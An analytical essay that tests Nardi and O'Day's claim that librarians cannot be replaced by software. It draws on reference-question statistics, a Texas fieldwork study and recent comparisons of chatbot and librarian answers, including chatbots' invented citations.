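After the first attempt fails, she tries a much broader term and combines it with "herbs". This produces ten articles. A couple of them mention St. John's wort, and one gives its botanical name, so she searches for that. The eight articles she gets are indexed under "antidepressive agents", which gives her a better term to combine with "alternative medicine". Finally, because she knows this physician practices evidence-based medicine, she repeats the search in a database of systematic reviews. She finds one more article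 there, which brings the total to 13.

Librarians judge a search by its precision, the share of retrieved articles that are relevant, and its recall, the share of all relevant articles in the database that the search retrieved. The last MEDLINE search had a precision of 12/15, or 80 percent. Its recall is unknown because nobody knows how many relevant articles MEDLINE contained. The librarian therefore has to judge when to stop, and Zick says this decision is usually intuitive. In medicine it is also uncomfortable, because another search might find an article that saves a life.

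Software could already do parts of this search. It could combine two sets of articles or discard those not in English, and many MEDLINE search engines translated a user's words into the official index terms, such as "ear infection" into "otitis media". It would have been harder to automate asking who the information was for, spotting the useful clue in an article about something slightly different, or remembering how this physician liked to work. The librarian also depended on colleagues she never met, who had read and indexed the articles in MEDLINE.

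Later research on expert searchers fits the example. Keith, Blandford and colleagues studied professional searchers in a corporate digital library and identified rewording the query as the key to success. In *Designing for Expert Information Finding Strategies*, Fields, Keith and Blandford observed librarians searching for clients and found that they used "relatively simple, yet effective" strategies. This finding only partly supports Nardi and O'Day, because a programmer can copy a simple strategy more easily than a mysterious one, although knowing when to use it may still take experience.

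### Software agents in the 1990s

The agent described in a report from the National Academies would do more or less all of a reference librarian's job. It would find out from the user what the request was, search the network for the best answer, and present that answer in the most useful form.

The agents that people could use did much less. Many were simple keyword alerts. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab had built more ambitious ones, which learned to sort email or pick out news articles by watching what the user did. Nwana (1996) complained in *Software agents* that researchers overused the word "agent", which hid how different their projects were.

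A keyword agent worked well for some of the requests that O'Day and Nardi describe, such as a quarterly check on competitors' finances. It could not help the client who wanted to know about plastics, because it could not ask why. O'Day and Nardi noticed, however, that some search programs had begun to ask users how recent the material should be and what kind they wanted, so designers had in effect borrowed the easiest questions from the reference interview.

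Other researchers, working on UC San Diego's *Library Agent*, filmed reference librarians helping students and analyzed the videos, hoping to build an "intelligent librarian avatar" for a virtual library. Nardi and O'Day had also studied librarians closely, and were impressed by how much an agent would have to do. But a detailed account of librarians' work is also useful to someone trying to automate it.

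### "Supported, but not replaced"

Nardi and O'Day conclude in the book that if clients looked at librarians' actual work, "they would understand that automated services cannot perform the same tasks." Earlier in the same chapter, they say that human expertise, judgment and creativity "can be supported, but not replaced" by computer-based tools. They don't limit either statement to the software of the 1990s.

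The argument from the fieldwork has several steps. Librarians interview their clients, choose among sources, revise their searches and remember what each client needs. The agents of the 1990s could do very little of this, so they could not replace librarians. The conclusion is that no computer-based tool can replace librarians, or human expertise in general.

The fieldwork is good evidence for what the librarians did. The claim about the agents of the 1990s is very plausible, but Nardi and O'Day did not test it by comparing how a librarian and a program handled the same requests. As a rough first test, they could have asked librarians to repeat the searches of clients who always searched for themselves.

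Two corporate libraries are also a narrow basis for a claim about librarians everywhere. Both belonged to large technology companies that paid for specialist staff, and Nardi thought Apple's might be the best industrial library in the world. It makes sense to study excellent librarians to learn what a good agent should do, but a program could replace a hurried or mediocre service without coming close to the librarians at Apple.

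A program also doesn't need to perform a librarian's tasks to make the librarian unnecessary. Zick's librarian has to consider what a search will cost, and her client waits for a fax, so it is worth settling the request carefully beforehand. Someone who can search at no extra charge and see the results at once can start with a poor query and improve it. They have less need for a reference interview, even if no program can conduct one.

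The last step is the weakest, because it depends on what future software will be able to do, and watching librarians cannot settle that. Librarians had made similar claims long before. According to *Reference Services and Information Access*, James Wyer wrote in a 1930 textbook that reference work "defies and transcends machinery" and would always need human intermediaries. Wyer could not have known about computers, and Nardi and O'Day, who knew a great deal about them, knew only those of their own time. They had criticized Bell and Gray for describing the future with too much certainty, but they did the same when they declared what computers would never do.

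The words "supported, but not replaced" come right after the story of the bank employees who told a customer that she was dealing with a computer. On a more sympathetic reading, then, Nardi and O'Day may have meant that people should remain responsible for decisions and should not hide behind a machine. Better software would not refute that, but it could refute what they wrote about librarians, which concerns the tasks software can perform.

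### Dividing the work

Nardi and O'Day were more moderate in their papers. In the 1996 *Libri* paper, which Zick quotes, they advised against seeing human and software agents as "vying for the same place in our world". They wanted workplaces designed so that each could do what it did best. That year they also wrote a newspaper article with Edward Valauskas, *Put a Good Librarian, Not Software, in Driver's Seat*, whose title suggests that software still has a role.

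Nardi had helped build agents herself. She worked with James Miller and David Wright on Apple Data Detectors, which they described in a 1998 article on programmable agents. The software recognized items such as email and web addresses in a text and offered the user a menu of actions. People could add new kinds of items and new actions. The program supported the user's judgment by doing the tedious work of finding an address and letting the user decide what to do with it. This worked because recognizing an address doesn't require knowing why anyone wants it.

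By 2003 O'Day and Nardi accepted that the personal service of a physical library was usually "not practical" for a digital one, where most people would search without a librarian. They still wanted librarians to be available to help users who were stuck or wanted to search better. This is a much smaller role than the one they had described at Hewlett-Packard and Apple.

Zick also expected librarians and agents to work together, but she was more specific about how they would divide the work. She thought that a good librarian was more competent than any agent "at this point in time, hands-down", and that a new one needed only about a year to get up to speed, but that librarians worked more slowly than software and cost more to keep. She predicted that agents would in time perform "lower-level reference" tasks competently, leaving librarians free to guide clients through the harder ones. She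 expected the harder tasks to stay with people because general artificial intelligence was "not yet within sight".

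## Reference work after web search and language models

Nardi and O'Day wrote that software could not replace librarians. They might have meant that no program would ever be able to do a librarian's tasks, or that employers would keep hiring librarians whatever software could do. They also called librarians a keystone species, so they might have meant that a library would suffer without librarians even if programs did the same tasks. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Apple, for example, laid off its librarians in 1997 even though no program could do their work.

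### Fewer questions, nearly as many librarians

The Association of Research Libraries, or ARL, whose members are mostly large university libraries in the United States and Canada, has figures on reference questions from 1991 on. These are its medians for one library over one year:

| Year | Reference questions | Library staff | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 125,103 | 271 | 18,290 |
| 1996 | 155,336 | 264 | 18,320 |
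| 1999 | 128,696 | 277 | 18,609 |
| 2009 | 55,416 | 249 | 23,303 |

In the ten years after *Information Ecologies* appeared, the number of reference questions fell by 57 percent while the number of students rose by 25 percent. Questions had peaked in 1996, the year of O'Day and Nardi's *Libri* paper, and were falling before Google launched in 1998.

Lewis (2010) argues in *Reference in the Age of Wikipedia, Or Not* that a first-year student who needs five scholarly sources for a short paper won't care that the library has five hundred once the open web has five good ones, particularly at two in the morning when the library is closed. Lewis, who ran a university library, expected graduate students and then faculty to go the same way. Search engines could therefore answer many of the questions librarians used to handle, without interviewing anyone.

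ARL itself warned that a simple count misses how much harder some questions have become, since people who still approach a librarian often need more help than before. In *Whose Decline?*, Applegate compared federal data for 2002 and 2004 and found that ARL's members were not typical. Questions fell at academic libraries generally, but questions per librarian rose at universities whose highest degree is usually a master's.

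The number of librarians held up much better than the number of reference questions. In *Role Reinvention, Structural Defense, or Resigned Surrender*, LeMaistre, Embry and colleagues (2012) report from federal statistics that questions at four-year academic libraries fell from nearly 700 a week in 1998 to fewer than 300 in 2008. The number of librarians there fell only slightly between 1996 and 2008, and at two-year colleges it did not change. The academic libraries cut assistants and student workers instead. Public libraries had as many qualified librarians as before, and the number of questions they received rose until about 2002 and then leveled off.

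The number of reference questions at the large research libraries has kept falling since. ARL counted 7.9 million at its university libraries in 2008–09. In 2023, all 126 members had about 4.8 million contacts with users, counting both reference questions and group presentations, according to infoDOCKET's *Association of Research Libraries (ARL) Releases 2023 Salary Data and Statistics* (2024). Questions therefore fell by at least 39 percent. Across academic libraries of every size, the median was 1,132 reference questions and consultations in the 2023–24 academic year, or about 22 a week, according to Goek's *The State of U.S. Academic Libraries* (2026).

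It is hard to tell how much of the recent decline is due to chatbots. The University of Virginia Library's *Association of Research Libraries Statistics* (2026) show 26,557 reference questions in the 2021 fiscal year, and the library recorded 15,423 in 2024, a drop of 42 percent. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But 2021 was a pandemic year in which, according to C&RL News, academic libraries handled 54 percent of such questions online, up from 16 percent in 2019. People who would normally have found their own way around the building may have had to write in.

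All these figures come from universities, colleges and public libraries, while Nardi and O'Day studied two companies. A corporate library has to justify its cost to executives who can close it in a week, as Apple's executives did, and its librarians have no students to teach when reference questions decline. The steady employment of academic librarians is therefore weak evidence about the employment of corporate librarians.

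### Ten libraries in Texas

LeMaistre and colleagues wanted to find out what else librarians were doing if they were answering far fewer questions. They used much the same methods as Nardi and O'Day. They spent 75 hours watching librarians at the reference desks of ten Texas libraries and another 18 hours following them elsewhere, and they interviewed long-serving staff about how the work had changed.

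They recorded 662 exchanges at the desks in 75 hours. Nearly a third were about technology, usually a printer, copier or fax machine. Only 12 percent were reference questions, and at most 4 percent, or about 26 exchanges, involved a reference interview, judging by how long the conversation lasted and how many questions the librarian asked.

The libraries had responded to the same technology in different ways. At the two large universities, librarians had mostly left the desk to assistants and students. The librarians instead taught classes, built web pages and visited professors, a change LeMaistre and colleagues call role reinvention. Two small four-year colleges kept the librarian's traditional job through what the study calls structural defense. They placed technicians and circulation staff nearby to take other questions, and gave the librarian a desk where students could sit down with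 notes and books. Reference questions made up 37 percent of exchanges at the small colleges, compared with 6 percent at the large universities.

The public libraries and two-year colleges had too little money for either solution. Their librarians worked long hours at the desk and spent much of that time on computer problems, an outcome LeMaistre and colleagues call resigned surrender. One public librarian explained the library's outreach events by saying, "Actually we're trying to keep our jobs."

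The percentages are rough because there were only two or three libraries of each kind. Still, the study is good evidence for the book's general argument that people in each setting can shape what a technology does there, and also for the limits of local choice, because the libraries with the worst outcome could not pay for a better one.

Reference questions may have declined partly because people had nowhere to sit, and not only because demand fell. A librarian who had worked at both a small college and a large university thought the height of the desk made a difference. At the college, students sat for as long as an hour, while at the university they stood, and some barely slowed down as they asked.

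Zick predicted that software would take over the easier questions and leave librarians the harder ones. At many desks the opposite happened, because people learned to look up topics themselves but still needed help with tasks such as fixing the printer. LeMaistre and colleagues cite studies from the 1970s in which about 40 percent of questions were substantive, meaning that they called for facts, interpretation or help with a subject. In two studies from 2008, the share was about a quarter in one and at most 12 percent in the other.

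*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) similarly suggests that if language models answered the questions people send in online, librarians could spend more time teaching and meeting researchers in person. The two large universities in Texas did something like this after web search arrived. But a library short of money may employ fewer people instead.

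### Comparing models with librarians

Several researchers have now put the same questions to librarians and to software, a comparison that Nardi and O'Day did not make. Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison in *Comparing five generative AI chatbots’ answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*. They are information scientists at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who search the medical literature for clinicians and summarize what they find. Such a summary has typically taken them about eight hours.

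The researchers took 45 clinical questions and wrote a summary for each. Between January and April 2025 they gave the same questions to free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 2.0 Flash, Copilot, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3. Pairs of information scientists then compared the main points of each chatbot's answer with those of the human summary.

Of the 225 chatbot answers, 47 (20.9 percent) made the same points as the summary, 177 agreed in part, and one did not agree at all. In 151 of the partial cases, the two answers agreed on everything they both covered, but one or both added something. The chatbot and human answers therefore did not conflict in 88 percent of all cases. The humans were more thorough. They alone added something in 81 cases, and the chatbot alone did so in 19.

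This measures agreement and doesn't show who was right, because no clinician checked either set of answers. The judges also knew which answers came from chatbots, and one member of each pair had written the human summary.

Chatbots scored much lower in an earlier test at Rider University. Sharon Whitfield and Sharon Yang gave four systems 28 questions that library users had asked by chat in 2023 and 2024, and scored the answers for accuracy, relevance, friendliness and instructiveness. Shen (2026), in *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions*, reports that Gemini earned 592 of a possible 1,120 points, ChatGPT 4.0 earned 542, ChatGPT 3.5 earned 502 and Copilot earned 433. Whitfield and Yang concluded that chatbots should supplement librarians, not replace them.

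Shen points out that both raters were reference librarians at the university and knew they were scoring chatbots. They did not score librarians' answers on the same scale, so we can't tell whether a librarian would have done better than 592. The models in both studies are now out of date, so their scores are useful as history but not as evidence of what software cannot do.

### The librarians' skills, one at a time

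Language models with search tools can now do most of what the librarians at Hewlett-Packard and Apple did in conversation and at a keyboard. A current chatbot can ask the client who wanted to know about plastics what the information is for, how recent it has to be and how much the client wants. Neither comparison tested this ability. Whitfield and Yang stopped after one question and one answer. The Vanderbilt questions already specified the patient, treatment, alternative and outcome of interest, which is roughly what a medical librarian hopes to know by the end of a reference interview.

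Chatbots often answer first and leave the user to correct them. This works well enough when another attempt takes a few seconds, but less well for people who cannot tell that an answer is missing something. A librarian who asks questions at the start may prevent a mistake that they would not have noticed.

A model choosing sources can compare any databases it can reach, but it often lacks access. Goek found that American academic libraries spend a third of their budgets on subscriptions, and a public chatbot usually cannot open what they have paid for. *How Well Does ChatGPT Handle Reference Inquiries?* found ChatGPT weakest on problems with access to electronic resources, and weak at finding particular items in a local collection. A better model would have the same trouble without access to the library's systems, but a library can fix this by connecting the model to them.

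Revising a search no longer requires a person either. A current model connected to MEDLINE could work through the St. John's wort search as Zick's librarian did. In an earlier study, Blasingame and colleagues found that three chatbots could write database queries but left out many relevant keywords and often got the official index terms wrong. A model that can run its own searches can look up those terms and try again, though deciding when to stop is still a problem, as it was for librarians.

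Chatbots can also save details about a user and use them months later, as the librarians did with their notes. An assistant with access to a company's email and documents could have more information about an engineer's project than any librarian did. Whether the engineer wants this is a good example of a know-why question.

Tact is harder to assess. In *From human to AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed 146 university students two answers to each of five reference requests, one from ChatGPT and one from a human, without identifying the source. The students trusted them about equally, with no statistically significant difference. This suggests that a chatbot's written manner is good enough for answering reference requests. It doesn't show that clients would feel as comfortable with a chatbot as Nardi said clients did with Apple's librarians, whom they knew. The equal trust is also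 slightly worrying, because students may not notice when one of the answers is wrong.

The claim about ability is therefore false for most of the tasks Nardi and O'Day based it on. An excellent librarian may still do some of them better, particularly for a client with a vague request and a lot at stake. None of these comparisons followed such a request from the first conversation to the final results.

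### Works that do not exist

Libraries have begun to build language models into their own services. The software company Ex Libris, for instance, sells an assistant for library catalogs that answers a question in a short paragraph and lists the documents it used. Vanderbilt's medical center runs its own version of GPT-4. In a test of that system, Blasingame and colleagues found that 83.3 percent of its answers contained all the most important points from summaries written by people, but the system also made up references.

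Invented references have become a problem for libraries. A language model can cite a book that doesn't exist, with a plausible title, a real author and a believable year. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list on which most of the books did not exist, because a freelance writer had used AI and not checked the result. Readers who ask a library for such a book need someone to tell them it doesn't exist. Confirming this can take longer than finding a real book, since the librarian has to rule out a misspelling, a different edition and a gap in the catalog.

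Jinio and Lastimosa (2026), in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, asked library workers on Reddit how they dealt with AI in their daily work, including made-up citations, and analyzed 19 comments from April 2026. People with a story to tell are the most likely to reply, so the comments cannot show how common these cases are.

The problem gives librarians new work, but it is a weak reason to say that libraries will always need them. Software can look up every title in a catalog before showing it to anyone, which would catch most invented titles. This check would help less when an article is real but does not support the claim the chatbot cites it for, because someone or something has to read the article to catch that error.

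### Are librarians still a keystone species?

Librarians are few enough to fit the biological definition of a keystone species. Goek reports 204 students for each academic library staff member, and librarians make up 35 percent of the staff, so there are about 580 students per librarian.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 percent fewer students would find what they needed without librarians. If we count heads instead of biomass in the measure that Power and colleagues proposed for biology, librarians would score 0.05 × 580, or 29, far above the threshold of 1. But almost any small group that does something useful will score well on this measure. The test should therefore be whether the total effect is large, and a loss of 5 percent would hardly transform a university.

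The usage figures suggest that the loss from having less help from librarians might not be large. Students kept finding enough to write their papers even as they asked librarians fewer and fewer questions, and the libraries at the large Texas universities kept working after librarians were taken off the desk. But LeMaistre and colleagues recorded what librarians did rather than how good the students' sources were, so they could not have detected a gradual decline in quality. Lewis's student, satisfied with five sources at two in the morning, also has no way of knowing whether a better one was missed.

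The case for librarians now depends more on work that users rarely see. Somebody has to choose databases, negotiate for them, and notice when an AI assistant gives bad answers. At Vanderbilt, the people who once only answered clinicians' questions now also test chatbots on those questions. Librarians also teach more than they did. ARL's *Research Library Trends* (2012) shows that group presentations rose by 74 percent between 1991 and 2011, while reference questions fell by 65 percent.

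Software has greatly reduced the need for librarians to help people search, but much less the need for them to assemble a collection and arrange access to it. At Hewlett-Packard and Apple, however, Nardi and O'Day studied the help with searching, so their fieldwork provides little evidence about how well a library would work if nobody chose its collection. Other professionals, such as purchasing staff or software engineers, might be able to take over some of the work of choosing the collection and arranging access.

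A library that kept its collection and its AI assistant but dismissed its librarians would provide better evidence. The comparison would have to measure the quality of what people found and last several years, because a collection built by librarians does not go out of date immediately after they leave.
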